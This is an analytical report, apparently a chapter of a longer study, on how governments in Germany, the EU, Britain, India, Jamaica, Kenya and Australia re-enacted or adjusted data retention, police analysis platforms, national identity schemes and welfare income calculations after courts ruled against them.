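In spring 2026 the federal interior ministry proposed powers to use data analysis platforms for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, and the justice ministry proposed one for prosecutions. A federal bill has since reached the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and its drafters give the 2023 judgment as a reason for legislating. They point out that no statute yet allows such platforms for prosecuting crimes and that the judges required a statute that does so expressly.

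The detectives' union read the ruling similarly. Its chair, Dirk Peglow, called on state interior ministers to pass constitutional laws quickly, so that officers would not have to fight organised crime and terrorism with the methods of twenty years ago. This reading is fair, since the judges accepted that the software finds things officers would otherwise miss. Bavaria's framework contract with Palantir has also helped the software spread, because it lets other states and the federal government get it without their own tender.

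Critics say that the new laws use the permission the court gave but neglect its conditions. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the judges' suggestions for reducing the intrusion, above all by choosing which data to include. A likely explanation is that excluding data would deprive police of what they value most, since Hesse's ministry had called the case log extremely important to its analysis. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the federal drafts do not stop officers from searching all the data for a single match, and that they leave open how to prevent discrimination.

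Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, raises an objection that could apply even to a law with a strict threshold for searches. Before anyone can run a search, police have to merge their files into a permanent pool, which includes data on victims and witnesses. The new powers set no storage periods and no threshold for what goes into the pool, which Botta considers enough to make them unconstitutional. In the first case, Hesse's minister said that the platform regularly synchronises with the source databases, so deletions there carry over. That may address how long the data stay, but not whose data police put in.

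By early December 2026 the court had apparently not decided either the Hesse or the Bavarian complaint. *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026) notes that new surveillance laws take a long time to reach the court. The first complaint against Hesse dates from 2019 and led to a ruling in February 2023. If the second takes as long, the court will decide it around the end of 2027, when Hesse's police will have been using the amended power for more than four years.

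## Annulled and passed again: communications data retention in Europe

Hesse's second police data law shows how one legislature responded to one ruling, but not what legislatures usually do. Data retention allows a better comparison because most EU countries passed much the same law, as a 2006 EU directive required, and in 2014 one court struck that directive down for all of them. Britain then had a replacement in about three months, Austria stopped storing everybody's records, and Germany passed a new law in 2015 that the authorities never enforced.

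### What companies had to keep

A data retention law makes phone and internet companies keep records about all their customers for a fixed time, in case the police or intelligence services ask for them. According to Agence Europe, the 2006 directive covered the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the device used and the location of mobile phones. Companies had to keep these records for six months to two years. The records leave out what people say or write, but they can show that someone rang an addiction helpline at two in the morning, for how long, and from which part of town.

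Courts treat the records differently depending on how much they reveal. *Subscriber data* are a customer's name, address and number. *Traffic data* show who contacted whom, when and for how long, and *location data* show where the phone was. IP addresses are harder to classify. An internet provider assigns one to each connection, and it may change often. With a log of who had which IP address, police can find the name of the customer behind one found on a server. Combined with other records, the same log can also help to reconstruct what a person has been reading.

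Communications data retention is an automated state system because the state decides what records private companies keep, and officials search those records at scale to identify people they don't yet know. It is a less obvious example than a police database because the companies hold the files.

### What the EU Court forbade and allowed

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg. It interprets EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. National judges must set aside any national Act that conflicts with EU law, so all 27 national legislatures are subject to strong-form review.

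The court annulled the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) sets out the court's reasons. The directive made companies store everyone's data, without limiting storage to times, places or people with some connection to serious crime. It barely restricted who could search the data, and it let countries choose a storage period without giving them criteria. Because the court had found several faults, governments could hope that a law correcting some of them, such as the loose rules on access, would survive a court challenge.

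Tele2, a phone company, stopped storing data in Sweden after the first ruling, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, on 21 December 2016, the court held that a country may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even with good safeguards on access. It allowed *targeted retention* against serious crime, meaning storage limited to certain people, places or periods. It also required police to get approval from a court or an independent body before searching the data.

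In a Spanish case in 2018, the court made the seriousness of crime required for police access depend on how much the data reveal. Police wanted the names of people who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone, and the court allowed this for ordinary crime because a name and address reveal little.

The judgment of 6 October 2020, *La Quadrature du Net*, joined French and Belgian cases and opened several exceptions:

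- A state facing a genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, may order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, under review by a court or independent body.
- Companies may have to store the IP addresses of all internet connections, for a limited time, to help fight serious crime.
- They may have to store everyone's basic identity data for any crime.
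- Police may order a company to preserve data it already holds, which people call a *quick freeze*.

The court also ruled that a state may order automated scanning of everybody's traffic and location data only to counter a threat to national security. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) lists the conditions, which include using models fixed in advance instead of self-learning ones, regularly re-examining the criteria, and having a person check each hit individually.

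The court upheld the main ban twice in 2022. In April, in an Irish murder case, it refused to let states treat serious crime as a threat to national security. It also said a country could choose areas for targeted retention by their average crime rate, without any sign that someone there was planning a crime. Table.Media's *Data retention* (2022) called the result another no with some major loopholes. In September, in *SpaceNet*, the court ruled on Germany's 2015 law, which required traffic data to be stored for ten weeks and location data for four, and excluded email. The judges held that even data stored this briefly reveals a great deal about a person's life, so the short periods did not justify a law that covered nearly everybody.

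The ruling of 30 April 2024 concerned Hadopi, a French agency that pursued illegal file-sharing. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people who shared films and music, and the agency got their names from internet providers and sent them warnings. This time the court held that storing everyone's IP addresses need not be a serious intrusion, and that states may therefore do it to fight ordinary crime. The state must guarantee a "genuinely watertight separation" between the addresses and other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's life. If the agency wants to link the same person to shared files a third time, a court or independent body must check first, and that check can't be fully automated.

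### Nine rounds in six countries

Many EU member states were still changing or reviewing their rules ten years after the first ruling, according to *The effect of Court of Justice of the European Union case-law* (2024), a survey of all 27 states by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. The table shows the number of months from the ruling to the passing of the next law.

| Country | Ruling | Reply | Months | What became of the scope |
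|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Constitutional Court voids the first law, March 2010 | New law, October 2015 | 67 | From six months for all records to ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data |
| Germany | EU Court rules against the 2015 law, September 2022 | Bill pending in December 2026 | 50 so far | IP addresses and some port numbers only, for three months |
| Belgium | Constitutional Court annuls the 2013 law, June 2015 | New law, May 2016 | 12 | Still everyone's data for a year, with stricter access |
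| Belgium | Constitutional Court annuls the core of the 2016 law, April 2021 | New law, July 2022 | 15 | Traffic and location data only in designated areas, IP addresses for everyone |
| Portugal | Constitutional Court strikes down the core of the 2008 law, April 2022 | New law, February 2024 | 22 | A year for everyone's identity data and IP addresses; the rest only with a judge's approval |
| United Kingdom | EU Court annuls the directive, April 2014 | Emergency Act, July 2014 | 3 | Nearly the same data, for up to a year |
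| United Kingdom | High Court finds the 2016 Act partly unlawful, April 2018 | Regulations, October 2018 | 6 | Same storage, with stricter access |
| Denmark | EU Court rules on Swedish and British laws, December 2016 | New law, March 2022 | 62 | Targeted storage, plus everyone's data on security grounds |
| Austria | Constitutional Court annuls retention, June 2014 | Preservation orders, 2018 | 46 | No general storage |

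British ministers moved fastest because their rules rested on the annulled directive. They announced an emergency bill on 10 July 2014, and it became the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act a week later. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, successfully challenged the Act in the High Court in 2015, but the judges delayed their order and the government appealed. Parliament then passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 about three weeks before the EU Court ruled on the 2014 Act. The Court of Appeal declared the 2014 Act unlawful in January 2018, when it had been out of force for a year. The 2016 Act expanded ministers' storage powers to cover "internet connection records", which show the online services a device has contacted.

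The claimants did change who could access the data. After losing again in 2018, the government allowed access to traffic and location data only for serious crime and set up an independent office to approve police requests. Belgium had made a similar compromise in 2016, keeping storage but tightening access. Governments seem to concede this easily, since police lose some searches but the records are still there. The EU Court doesn't accept the compromise because it treats storing the data as an intrusion, whether or not anyone looks at them.

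In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the country's data retention law without rejecting retention outright. The European Commission then pressed Germany to pass the law again, suing it in 2012 for failing to carry out the directive and asking for a fine of more than €315,000 a day. The case ended when the EU Court annulled the directive. In 2015 Parliament nonetheless passed a new law with shorter storage periods, and storage was to begin on 1 July 2017. SpaceNet, an internet provider in Munich, challenged the law, and in June 2017 an appeal court in Münster ruled that the company did not have to comply. A few days before storage was due to start, the regulator suspended enforcement for all providers. Although Germany had re-enacted its law, González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026), in *Towards new EU data retention rules*, describe the country as having had no mandatory retention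 in force since 2010.

SpaceNet and Tele2 suggest that opponents of retention have an advantage over people on a police watchlist, because a company knows exactly what the law makes it store, pays for the storage and can afford lawyers.

Belgium and Denmark adopted targeted retention, as the EU Court had suggested. Belgium selects judicial districts and police zones by their rate of serious crime, and adds sensitive places such as airports and stations. Denmark selects squares of three kilometres by three where reports of serious crime, or residents convicted of it, are well above the national average, and it also covers convicted people individually. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), writing for two digital rights groups that oppose retention, say in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention plans* that the Belgian criteria cover almost the entire country.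 The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld the geographical rules in 2024, so the EU Court has not had the chance to rule on whether such broad coverage still counts as targeted. The question matters less in Denmark at present, because the government has also ordered companies to keep everyone's data on national security grounds and has renewed the order each year.

Portugal narrowed its law most clearly, but only on the second attempt. In 2023 its parliament voted to restore general storage of traffic and location data, with a retention period of a few months. The president sent the text to the Constitutional Court before signing it. The court rejected it that December, and parliament dropped general storage of those data two months later. Court review before a law takes effect can therefore settle within weeks an issue that took five years in Belgium.

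Austria's police can still ask for data that companies keep for billing, and they can have specified data preserved for up to 12 months. In Slovenia, whose court annulled retention in July 2014, a preservation order lasts 30 days and authorities can extend it once, to 60. Romania's court annulled a first law in 2009 and a second in 2014, and no third has followed. The Netherlands has had no general retention since a court in The Hague suspended its law in 2015. However, according to González Vidal and Mildebrath, the Dutch government has become a vocal supporter of new EU rules because it wants to end the legal uncertainty at home.

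### The British immigration exemption

Britain also had a smaller cycle over a related right. EU data protection law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, lets people see the records an organisation holds about them. The Data Protection Act 2018 allowed the Home Office to refuse where disclosure would be likely to harm "effective immigration control". Migrants and their lawyers often need those records to find out why an application failed or correct a mistake. Early on, the Home Office used the exemption in roughly six out of ten requests.

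The Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in May 2021. The judges accepted that a state may have such an exemption, but EU law requires legislation to set out specific safeguards against abuse, and the Act had none. The court gave the government until the end of January 2022 to correct this. Under EU law, only the EU Court could delay a ruling in this way, but the British judges concluded that they could do so after Brexit.

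The government's first rewrite, in January 2022, mostly required the Home Office to have a policy document and take account of it. In March 2023 the High Court found this unlawful too, because the safeguards were still in a policy that ministers could change, not in the legislation. The Court of Appeal agreed that December. New regulations in March 2024 put the safeguards in the legislation. Officials must decide case by case, weigh the person's rights and vulnerability, record the decision and normally tell the person that the exemption has been used.

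The second rewrite came 34 months after the government's first defeat. The exemption remains, under tighter rules, and the refusals themselves may not have changed much. In the Welsh facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal accepted that a police force could put its limits in a published policy, but here the legal text expressly required legislation and the judges would not accept less.

### Germany's bill and the EU's plans in late 2026

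The German cabinet adopted a new bill in April 2026, which Kurmann (2026), in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, counts as the third attempt to introduce retention. The bill contains both minimum storage of IP addresses, which the CDU/CSU proposed in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Verbrechensaufklärung* (2024), and preservation orders, which the FDP proposed in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Sicherungsanordnung für Verkehrsdaten in der Strafprozessordnung* (2024). These two narrower ideas had competed in the previous parliament.

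The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), sent to the Bundestag on 19 June, would require internet providers to store the IP address of every connection for three months. It argues that providers now keep these addresses for a few days at most, so requests often come too late. Prosecutors could also order a company to preserve other traffic data for up to three months, and a court could extend this once. The bill's last main element would restore the wider police practice of requesting data on all the phones near a mast, which Germany's highest criminal court, not the EU Court, had restricted.

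The detectives' union, the BDK (2025), welcomed an earlier draft as overdue after eight years in which the rules had been suspended in practice. The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts disagreed sharply at a committee hearing on 7 October. Much of the argument concerns the three-month storage period, since the EU Court allows only what is strictly necessary. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the Piratenpartei, a small party that opposes the bill, cites Federal Criminal Police Office figures on about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse images. Police could have traced about 85% of them with 14 days' storage and about 90% with 26 days'. The police office and the government reply that other crimes may take longer to come to light. This is plausible, but the bill justifies the longer period with police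 experience rather than comparable figures.

Under the bill, police would need only an initial suspicion of some offence to ask who was using an IP address. The bill doesn't limit these requests to a list of serious crimes or require a judge's approval. The government also rules out an expiry date and sees no need for a separate evaluation. These choices probably comply with the 2024 ruling if the addresses are kept separate from other data, but they would have been much harder to defend before that ruling. On 16 November the bill was still before the Bundestag.

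The EU's own proposal is less advanced. The Commission had planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. The assessment was still unpublished in July, and González Vidal and Mildebrath thought the prospects were more uncertain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission seems not to have published a proposal by late November.

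Most governments want a data retention law. In a 2025 survey by the Council presidency, the 15 states that replied regarded targeted retention as insufficient, and most supported storing data for around a year. The evidence that retention solves crimes is thin. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police could not give reliable figures on how often the data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 countries, which Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe, did find that crime fell at least a year after a country introduced retention. The fall seems to have come from deterrence, not from more arrests. If so, retention works by making people feel watched, which is awkward for governments because the feeling of constant surveillance was one of the harms the court objected to in 2014.

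### Whether the EU Court softened

Berthélémy and Lund argue that the court began to give way in 2020. The rulings partly support them. The judges first allowed only targeted storage to fight crime, then general storage of IP addresses to fight serious crime, and later, under conditions, to fight any crime. EDRi, the network Berthélémy works for, notes in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) that the court sat in full for the 2024 ruling, which it does only in exceptional cases.

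There is also some direct evidence that government resistance mattered. Maciej Szpunar was the advocate general in the French copyright case, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges. According to Berthélémy and Lund, he urged the court to be more pragmatic because member states were refusing to apply its rulings, and the court largely followed him.

The national security exception has become wider in practice than it was on paper. The 2020 judgment does not allow systematic general storage, yet Berthélémy and Lund describe such storage as permanent in practice in France and Denmark. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the legal scholar L. M. Landerer, who says that French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat since 1994. France also appears to let police freeze data that companies stored for security reasons and use it to investigate crime, although the EU Court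 permits access only for the purpose for which the data was stored or a more important one.

The court has, however, refused general storage of traffic and location data to fight crime every time it has ruled on the question, in 2016, 2020 and twice in 2022. Governments had described their practical difficulties to it at length, and about 20 of them submitted observations in the most significant cases. The court has also refused to let national courts keep unlawful retention laws in force for a transitional period. This makes its remedy harsher than in Germany and Canada, where courts commonly delay the date on which a law becomes invalid. The 2024 ruling derives partly from the Spanish SIM card case, in which the court had already tied the seriousness of the crime to how much the data reveal.

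Scholars disagree about whether the 2024 ruling was a turnaround, a refinement or a decision about one unusual French agency. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national privacy regulators, says the ruling's reasoning cannot justify storing traffic and location data. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, the Commission and most governments think the ruling made data retention possible again. The court has clearly become more permissive about IP addresses. For a decade it has consistently opposed crime-fighting laws that require storing traffic and location data, but it allows states a security exception that some of them use all the time.

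Belgium's 2022 law will test that position. In September 2026 Szpunar advised the court on the part that lets companies keep data to detect fraud and attacks on their networks. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) reports that he would find the Belgian rules unlawful, because they leave too much to the companies and don't separate the categories of data. But he would also extend the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, so that a state could order general storage if companies kept each category strictly apart throughout. He thinks this would be simpler than the present rules, which leave companies holding several overlapping sets of data for different purposes. The judges have not yet ruled, and his opinion does not bind them. If they adopt it, Belgium will lose again, but its parliament could then pass a fourth law requiring companies to store everyone's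 traffic and location data, with each category kept apart.

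## National identity databases in India, Jamaica and Kenya

Between 2018 and 2021, courts in India, Jamaica and Kenya ruled against all or part of national identity schemes, but all three countries run one today. These schemes give each resident a number linked to fingerprints or other body measurements, so that officials and shops with scanners can check who someone is. As with data retention in Europe, the governments conceded something each time. Jamaica changed its law the most. Companies in India lost access to the system but have since regained much of it. Kenya's second scheme began with the same fault as its first.

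### What India's judges upheld and what they removed

Aadhaar, India's system, started in 2009 and had no statute until 2016. It links a 12-digit number to a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. Laursen's *India's Biometric ID System Registered 1 Billion People* (2018) reports that about a billion people had registered by the time the Supreme Court ruled on it. When someone collects subsidised food, for example, the shop scans a finger and the central database confirms or rejects the match.

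In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), four of the five Supreme Court judges upheld the core of Aadhaar, India's national identity system. They allowed the state to require Aadhaar for welfare paid from central funds, because these schemes cost about 3% of national income and officials had struggled to work out who was entitled to the money. The judges thought the intrusion on privacy was small, since the authority that runs Aadhaar collects little data and doesn't learn where or why people use their numbers. They admitted that enrolment, though voluntary in law, was in effect compulsory for anyone who needed these benefits.

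Opponents argued that Aadhaar shut out eligible people when a scan failed. The authority claimed 99.76% accuracy, and the majority answered that scrapping Aadhaar would make those 99.76% suffer. That argument is weak because most of them could presumably have proved their identity another way, and a 0.24% failure rate would affect 2.4 million people in a billion. The majority did require an alternative for people whose fingerprints or irises no longer match. It also ruled that the state may not demand an Aadhaar number for earned pensions or school admissions.

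The judges struck down several parts of the scheme:

- Section 57 let any company use Aadhaar to verify people on the basis of a contract.
- A government circular told phone companies to check all existing customers against Aadhaar, with no statute behind it.
- Regulations let the authority archive its records of each check for five years. The judges allowed six months.
- An official of joint secretary rank could release data for reasons of national security. The judges invited Parliament to pass a new version that required a more senior officer, preferably together with a judicial one.

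IndiaSpend's *Host of private companies, organisations shut out of Aadhaar* reported that the ruling also barred compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act, partly because it set up no independent regulator.

### How companies got back in

The government restored some of the companies' access within six months. It issued a temporary ordinance on 2 March 2019, and Parliament passed a bill to replace it that July, according to PRS Legislative Research's *What are the latest changes to Aadhaar* (2019). The new Act deleted section 57, but the bill's stated aims, which TaxGuru reproduces, included letting phone companies and banks accept Aadhaar from customers who choose to offer it. The Act also let individuals file criminal complaints in some circumstances, as the court had suggested. It raised the rank needed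 for national security disclosures to secretary, but did not involve a judge.

N. K. Premachandran, an opposition MP, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the bill violated the judgment. The dispute stems from one sentence in which the majority condemned letting companies verify people's identities, "that too on the basis of a contract", because it would enable commercial exploitation of their data. A statute can cure the fault if it lay in relying on a contract, but no statute that lets companies back in can do so if the fault lay in commercial use itself.

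iSPIRT, an Indian software industry group, defends the first reading in *Why the SC ruling on 'Private Players' use of Aadhaar*. It points out that the judges thought there might be no problem with people volunteering their card as proof of identity. When they ruled on the links with phone and bank accounts, they also did not object that phone companies and most banks are private. This is a fair point, since the majority rejected the phone circular for lack of a supporting law. But the argument works better for banks and phone companies, which have legal duties to identify their customers, than for businesses that would just find Aadhaar convenient.

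On 31 January 2025 the government opened the system to such businesses too, by amending rules from 2020 so that a private body can apply to use Aadhaar for the purposes the rules list. The *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) from India's Ministry of Electronics & IT mentions online shopping, travel, tourism, hospitality and health. ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) notes that a company needs approval for its proposal. There is now a legal basis and a check on each applicant, which section 57 lacked, so the legality objection has largely gone. The worry about commercial exploitation has returned, and how serious it is depends on how strictly officials judge proposals.

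India's Supreme Court refused in January 2021 to review its 2018 judgment, with Chandrachud again dissenting. In 2019 it had agreed to hear a challenge to the amending Act, but it seems not to have decided the case.

### Jamaica loses an Act and writes another

Jamaica's first identification Act passed on 21 November 2017 with 268 amendments and the opposition absent, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's timeline of the National Identification System, *NIDS Timeline* (2019). Julian Robinson, an opposition MP, challenged the Act in court before the government brought it into force. His party supported a national ID in principle, and he asked the judges to rule only against particular sections.

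In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), the Supreme Court of Jamaica unanimously struck down the whole national identity Act. The Act would have made it a crime for citizens and residents to refuse to enrol without a reasonable excuse. Enrolling would have required a photograph, fingerprints, eye colour and a signature, and the authority could also have collected iris scans, vein patterns and blood type. Public bodies would have had to demand a person's identity number or card before providing goods or services, even if the person had a valid passport. The database would also have held each person's tax, passport, health and welfare numbers.

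Chief Justice Bryan Sykes concluded that the state could use the scheme to build profiles of people across its databases. Outside bodies could access the database to verify someone's identity. He thought the maximum fine for misusing the information, 500,000 Jamaican dollars, was low enough for a rich company to accept as a business cost. No independent body would audit the authority. He added that even a voluntary scheme would be unconstitutional if the stored data were so poorly protected, so making enrolment optional would not have been a safe response to the ruling.

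The judges compared the Act closely with Aadhaar, which an Indian court had upheld less than seven months earlier. Sykes listed more than a dozen protections that Aadhaar had and the Jamaican scheme lacked. He preferred Chandrachud's dissent to the majority's view on oversight. India's government had given its court extensive evidence about welfare fraud and how the technology worked, whereas Jamaica's government relied on one affidavit with a policy paper attached and never explained why a voluntary system would not be enough.

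Neither side presented arguments on whether part of the Act could survive. Justice David Batts held that none of it could, because the scheme depended on everyone taking part.

*Risking identity* (2020), a case study of the failed system, faults Jamaica for proceeding without enough public consultation. The government's second attempt was slower. It tabled a new bill in December 2020, and a joint committee invited public submissions and held 31 meetings on it, according to Parliament. The House passed the bill on 13 October 2021 and the Senate on 19 November, 31 months after the ruling.

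Enrolment under the new Act is voluntary, as the Prime Minister promised in *Government Tables New NIDS and Registration Act* (2020), from Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister. The Parliament of Jamaica's *The National Identification and Registration Act 2021* (2021), the August 2021 text of the bill, provides for an appeal tribunal, a National Databases Inspectorate and a review of the Act. Its long title mentions only the identification system and connected matters. The old title included compiling statistics on people's economic and "general activities", which Sykes treated as a sign that the state meant to track them. The new title removes a purpose that officials could have cited to justify tracking people, but it doesn't prevent tracking.

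The Jamaica Observer's *House passes NIDS Bill* (2021) reports that the new law fully addresses the deficiencies the court found. The law does so on compulsion but only mostly on data, since the system still collects a facial image, fingerprints and a signature, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Jamaica's National Identification System proposal raises privacy concerns* (2021). The law's effect on oversight will depend on the inspectorate. Sykes wanted a body independent of the authority, with the power to examine its operations and punish serious breaches.

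### Kenya's missing assessment

Kenya created its system, Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"), in 2018 through an amendment in an Act that made miscellaneous changes to many laws. The amendment allowed officials to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. In April 2019 the High Court let registration go ahead but temporarily barred the government from making it compulsory, collecting DNA or GPS data, or tying the number to public services, according to the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Kenya Huduma Namba stopped* (2020).

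Kenya's High Court gave its final judgment on 30 January 2020. The judges considered such a system to be in the public interest, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court rules new controversial ID system must be accompanied by* (2020) reports. They ruled out the DNA and GPS data and called the privacy framework "inadequate and totally wanting", but allowed the government to proceed once it had an adequate one. The ruling was mainly about legality, and Parliament had already partly addressed the problem by passing a Data Protection Act while the case was pending.

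The government soon said it had begun the process of issuing numbers and cards, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*. By September 2021, officials had spent ten billion shillings (about $90 million) and issued more than ten million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The following month the High Court quashed the rollout because officials had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's data that the new Act requires before high-risk processing. The judge held that the Act applied even though officials had collected the data before it existed. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend his order, partly because the government was already complying with it.

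A new government gave up Huduma Namba and announced Maisha Namba ("life number") in November 2023. The new system consists of a chip card, a digital ID, a personal number and a master population register. On 5 December Justice John Chigiti suspended it because there was no impact assessment. That mistake is hard to excuse, since the government had lost on this point two years earlier and could have done an assessment without changing the system.

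The suspension lasted less than three months. Chigiti lifted it on 23 February 2024, citing a similar case in another division of the High Court, according to The Standard's *High Court lifts order stopping Maisha Namba rollout*. He transferred the claim there without deciding whether the scheme was lawful. Campaigners warned the government not to treat this as permission to continue, but officials resumed printing cards. Another group, Haki na Sheria, had also asked the court to find Maisha Namba unconstitutional. Kenya appears to have kept issuing the cards since, with no final ruling on whether the system is constitutional.

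The duty to assess risks first still has force in Kenya. In May 2025 the High Court found that Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that paid people to register their biometric data, had broken the same Act. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, mentions the lack of an impact assessment among the concerns.

### Each objection and its reply

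In the table, "met" means the new rules fix the defect the judges found, "partly met" means some of the defect remains, and "restored" means the government brought most of it back.

| Country | Court's objection | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Phone companies had to check customers against Aadhaar without a statute | Customers may choose Aadhaar under the 2019 Act | Met |
| India | Companies could verify people by contract | Banks and phone companies returned in 2019, others could apply from 2025 | Restored, with a legal basis and government approval |
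| India | A joint secretary could release data for national security | A secretary must decide, but no judge takes part | Partly met |
| Jamaica | Enrolment was compulsory, with a criminal penalty | Enrolment is voluntary | Met |
| Jamaica | The state took more biometric data than it had justified | Facial image, fingerprints and signature | Mostly met |
| Jamaica | No independent body oversaw the authority | Inspectorate and appeal tribunal | Met on paper |
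| Kenya | The state collected DNA and GPS data | The later scheme apparently uses neither | Met |
| Kenya | The data protection framework was inadequate | Data Protection Act | Met on paper |
| Kenya | Officials had not assessed the risks to data | They launched the next scheme without an assessment | Restored |

### From voluntary to necessary

India and Jamaica have gone through similar steps. Judges object to compulsion or open-ended use, and the government responds with a voluntary card. The card is of little use until banks, shops and agencies accept it, so officials encourage them to do so. As more of them accept it, life gets a little harder for people without it, and eventually most people find that refusing isn't worth the trouble. Few of these steps need a vote in Parliament. Ministers can widen access through rules, as India's did in 2025, and a bank may not need a new rule at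 all. The steps are also difficult to challenge in court because judges mainly look for legal compulsion. In India, judges upheld a scheme that they knew was compulsory in practice for the poor.

Kenya's scheme became necessary more directly. Adults there need a national ID card anyway, and the government made Maisha Namba the new version of it. When Chigiti suspended the scheme, a backlog of 600,000 people waiting for new or replacement cards built up, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. He did not cite the backlog as his reason for lifting the order, but any judge asked to stop the scheme again will have to consider the people who can't get an ID.

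Jamaica is the best test of this pattern, because the most complete defeat led to the largest redesign. This is plausibly because legislators have to vote on every clause again when judges void a whole Act, including clauses nobody challenged, whereas India's Parliament only had to amend a few sections. But the Jamaican Act had also never been in force, so the government had no cards to withdraw and no agencies that depended on them. India had a billion people enrolled, and Kenya had already paid for millions of cards. The lack of an operating system may also have made it easier for the Jamaican judges to void everything. Hamburg and Hesse differed in the same way, as Hamburg lost a police power it had never used, while Hesse kept a working one for months. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of voiding the whole Act from the effect of ruling before the system was in use.

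These three cases also cannot show how often identity schemes return after court rulings against them, since they are well known partly because their schemes returned. Taiwan's constitutional court struck down compulsory fingerprinting for identity cards in 2005, and the government issued the cards without fingerprints. After the Philippine Supreme Court voided a national ID scheme in 1998, Congress took 20 years to pass a law for another.

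The Jamaican system is still too new to count as an exception. All members of the bankers' association had begun accepting the card by the summer of 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026). In November the government was pressing people to register to get disaster relief. Prime Minister Andrew Holness argued that the numbers would prevent fraud and duplication. In RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief*, Gavin Myers, who runs the watchdog National Integrity Action, doubted that strict identity checks straight after a disaster would be productive. The Act that the court voided was more lenient, because it suspended the duty to show a number during a public disaster.

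If officials turned away a hurricane victim for lacking an identity number, the 2019 judgment would help the victim's case. Batts accepted that people normally have to prove who they are to get public services, but held that the state could not make one card the only proof. If officials accepted other documents but served cardholders faster, a claim would be much harder to win.

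## Changing the rule the court applied: retroactive validation, immunity and amended rights

Kenya's High Court delayed two identity schemes because an ordinary Act required officials to assess the risks to people's data first. Kenya's Parliament could have tried to repeal that duty. Governments have this option whenever a case depends mainly on a statute, and they may not need to change the software. Legislatures have declared past unlawful conduct lawful (*retroactive validation*), protected companies from lawsuits for helping the government, and reworded the right that claimants relied on.

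### Australia's "income apportionment"

Australian welfare payments fall as earnings rise. Until December 2020, officials had to count wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. This was often difficult because many payslips gave a total without saying which days the person had worked, and pay periods often overlapped two of the fortnights used by Centrelink, the welfare agency. Officials therefore spread the total evenly over every day of the pay period, a method called *income apportionment*, and from 2003 the department's software did the same.

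The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, gives the example of a casual worker with a $1,400 payslip covering 14 days (Anderson, 2023, *Lessons in lawfulness*). The worker earned $1,120 of it in one Centrelink fortnight and $280 in the next, but apportionment puts $700 in each. Whether this does any harm depends on the size of the benefit. The table uses a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight.

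| Full benefit per fortnight | Paid if wages count when earned | Paid if wages are spread evenly | Effect of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $0 + $300 = $300 | $100 + $100 = $200 | Worker loses $100 |
| $600 | $190 + $600 = $790 | $400 + $400 = $800 | Worker gains $10 |

On the smaller benefit, the wages from the busy fortnight have already reduced that fortnight's payment to nothing. Spreading the wages moves some of them into the quiet fortnight, where they reduce a payment the worker should have received in full. If Centrelink reviewed the worker's file years later using this method, it could demand $100 the worker didn't owe.

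In October 2020 a senator questioned how Centrelink apportioned income, and in February 2021 a tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation. The agencies paused thousands of reviews and took legal advice, but did not brief the Ombudsman until February 2023. That August, the Ombudsman found that Centrelink had been apportioning income unlawfully since at least 2003, though he accepted that officials had genuinely misunderstood the law. No court had struck down the practice, but ministers accepted that it was unlawful, and Parliament later validated it.

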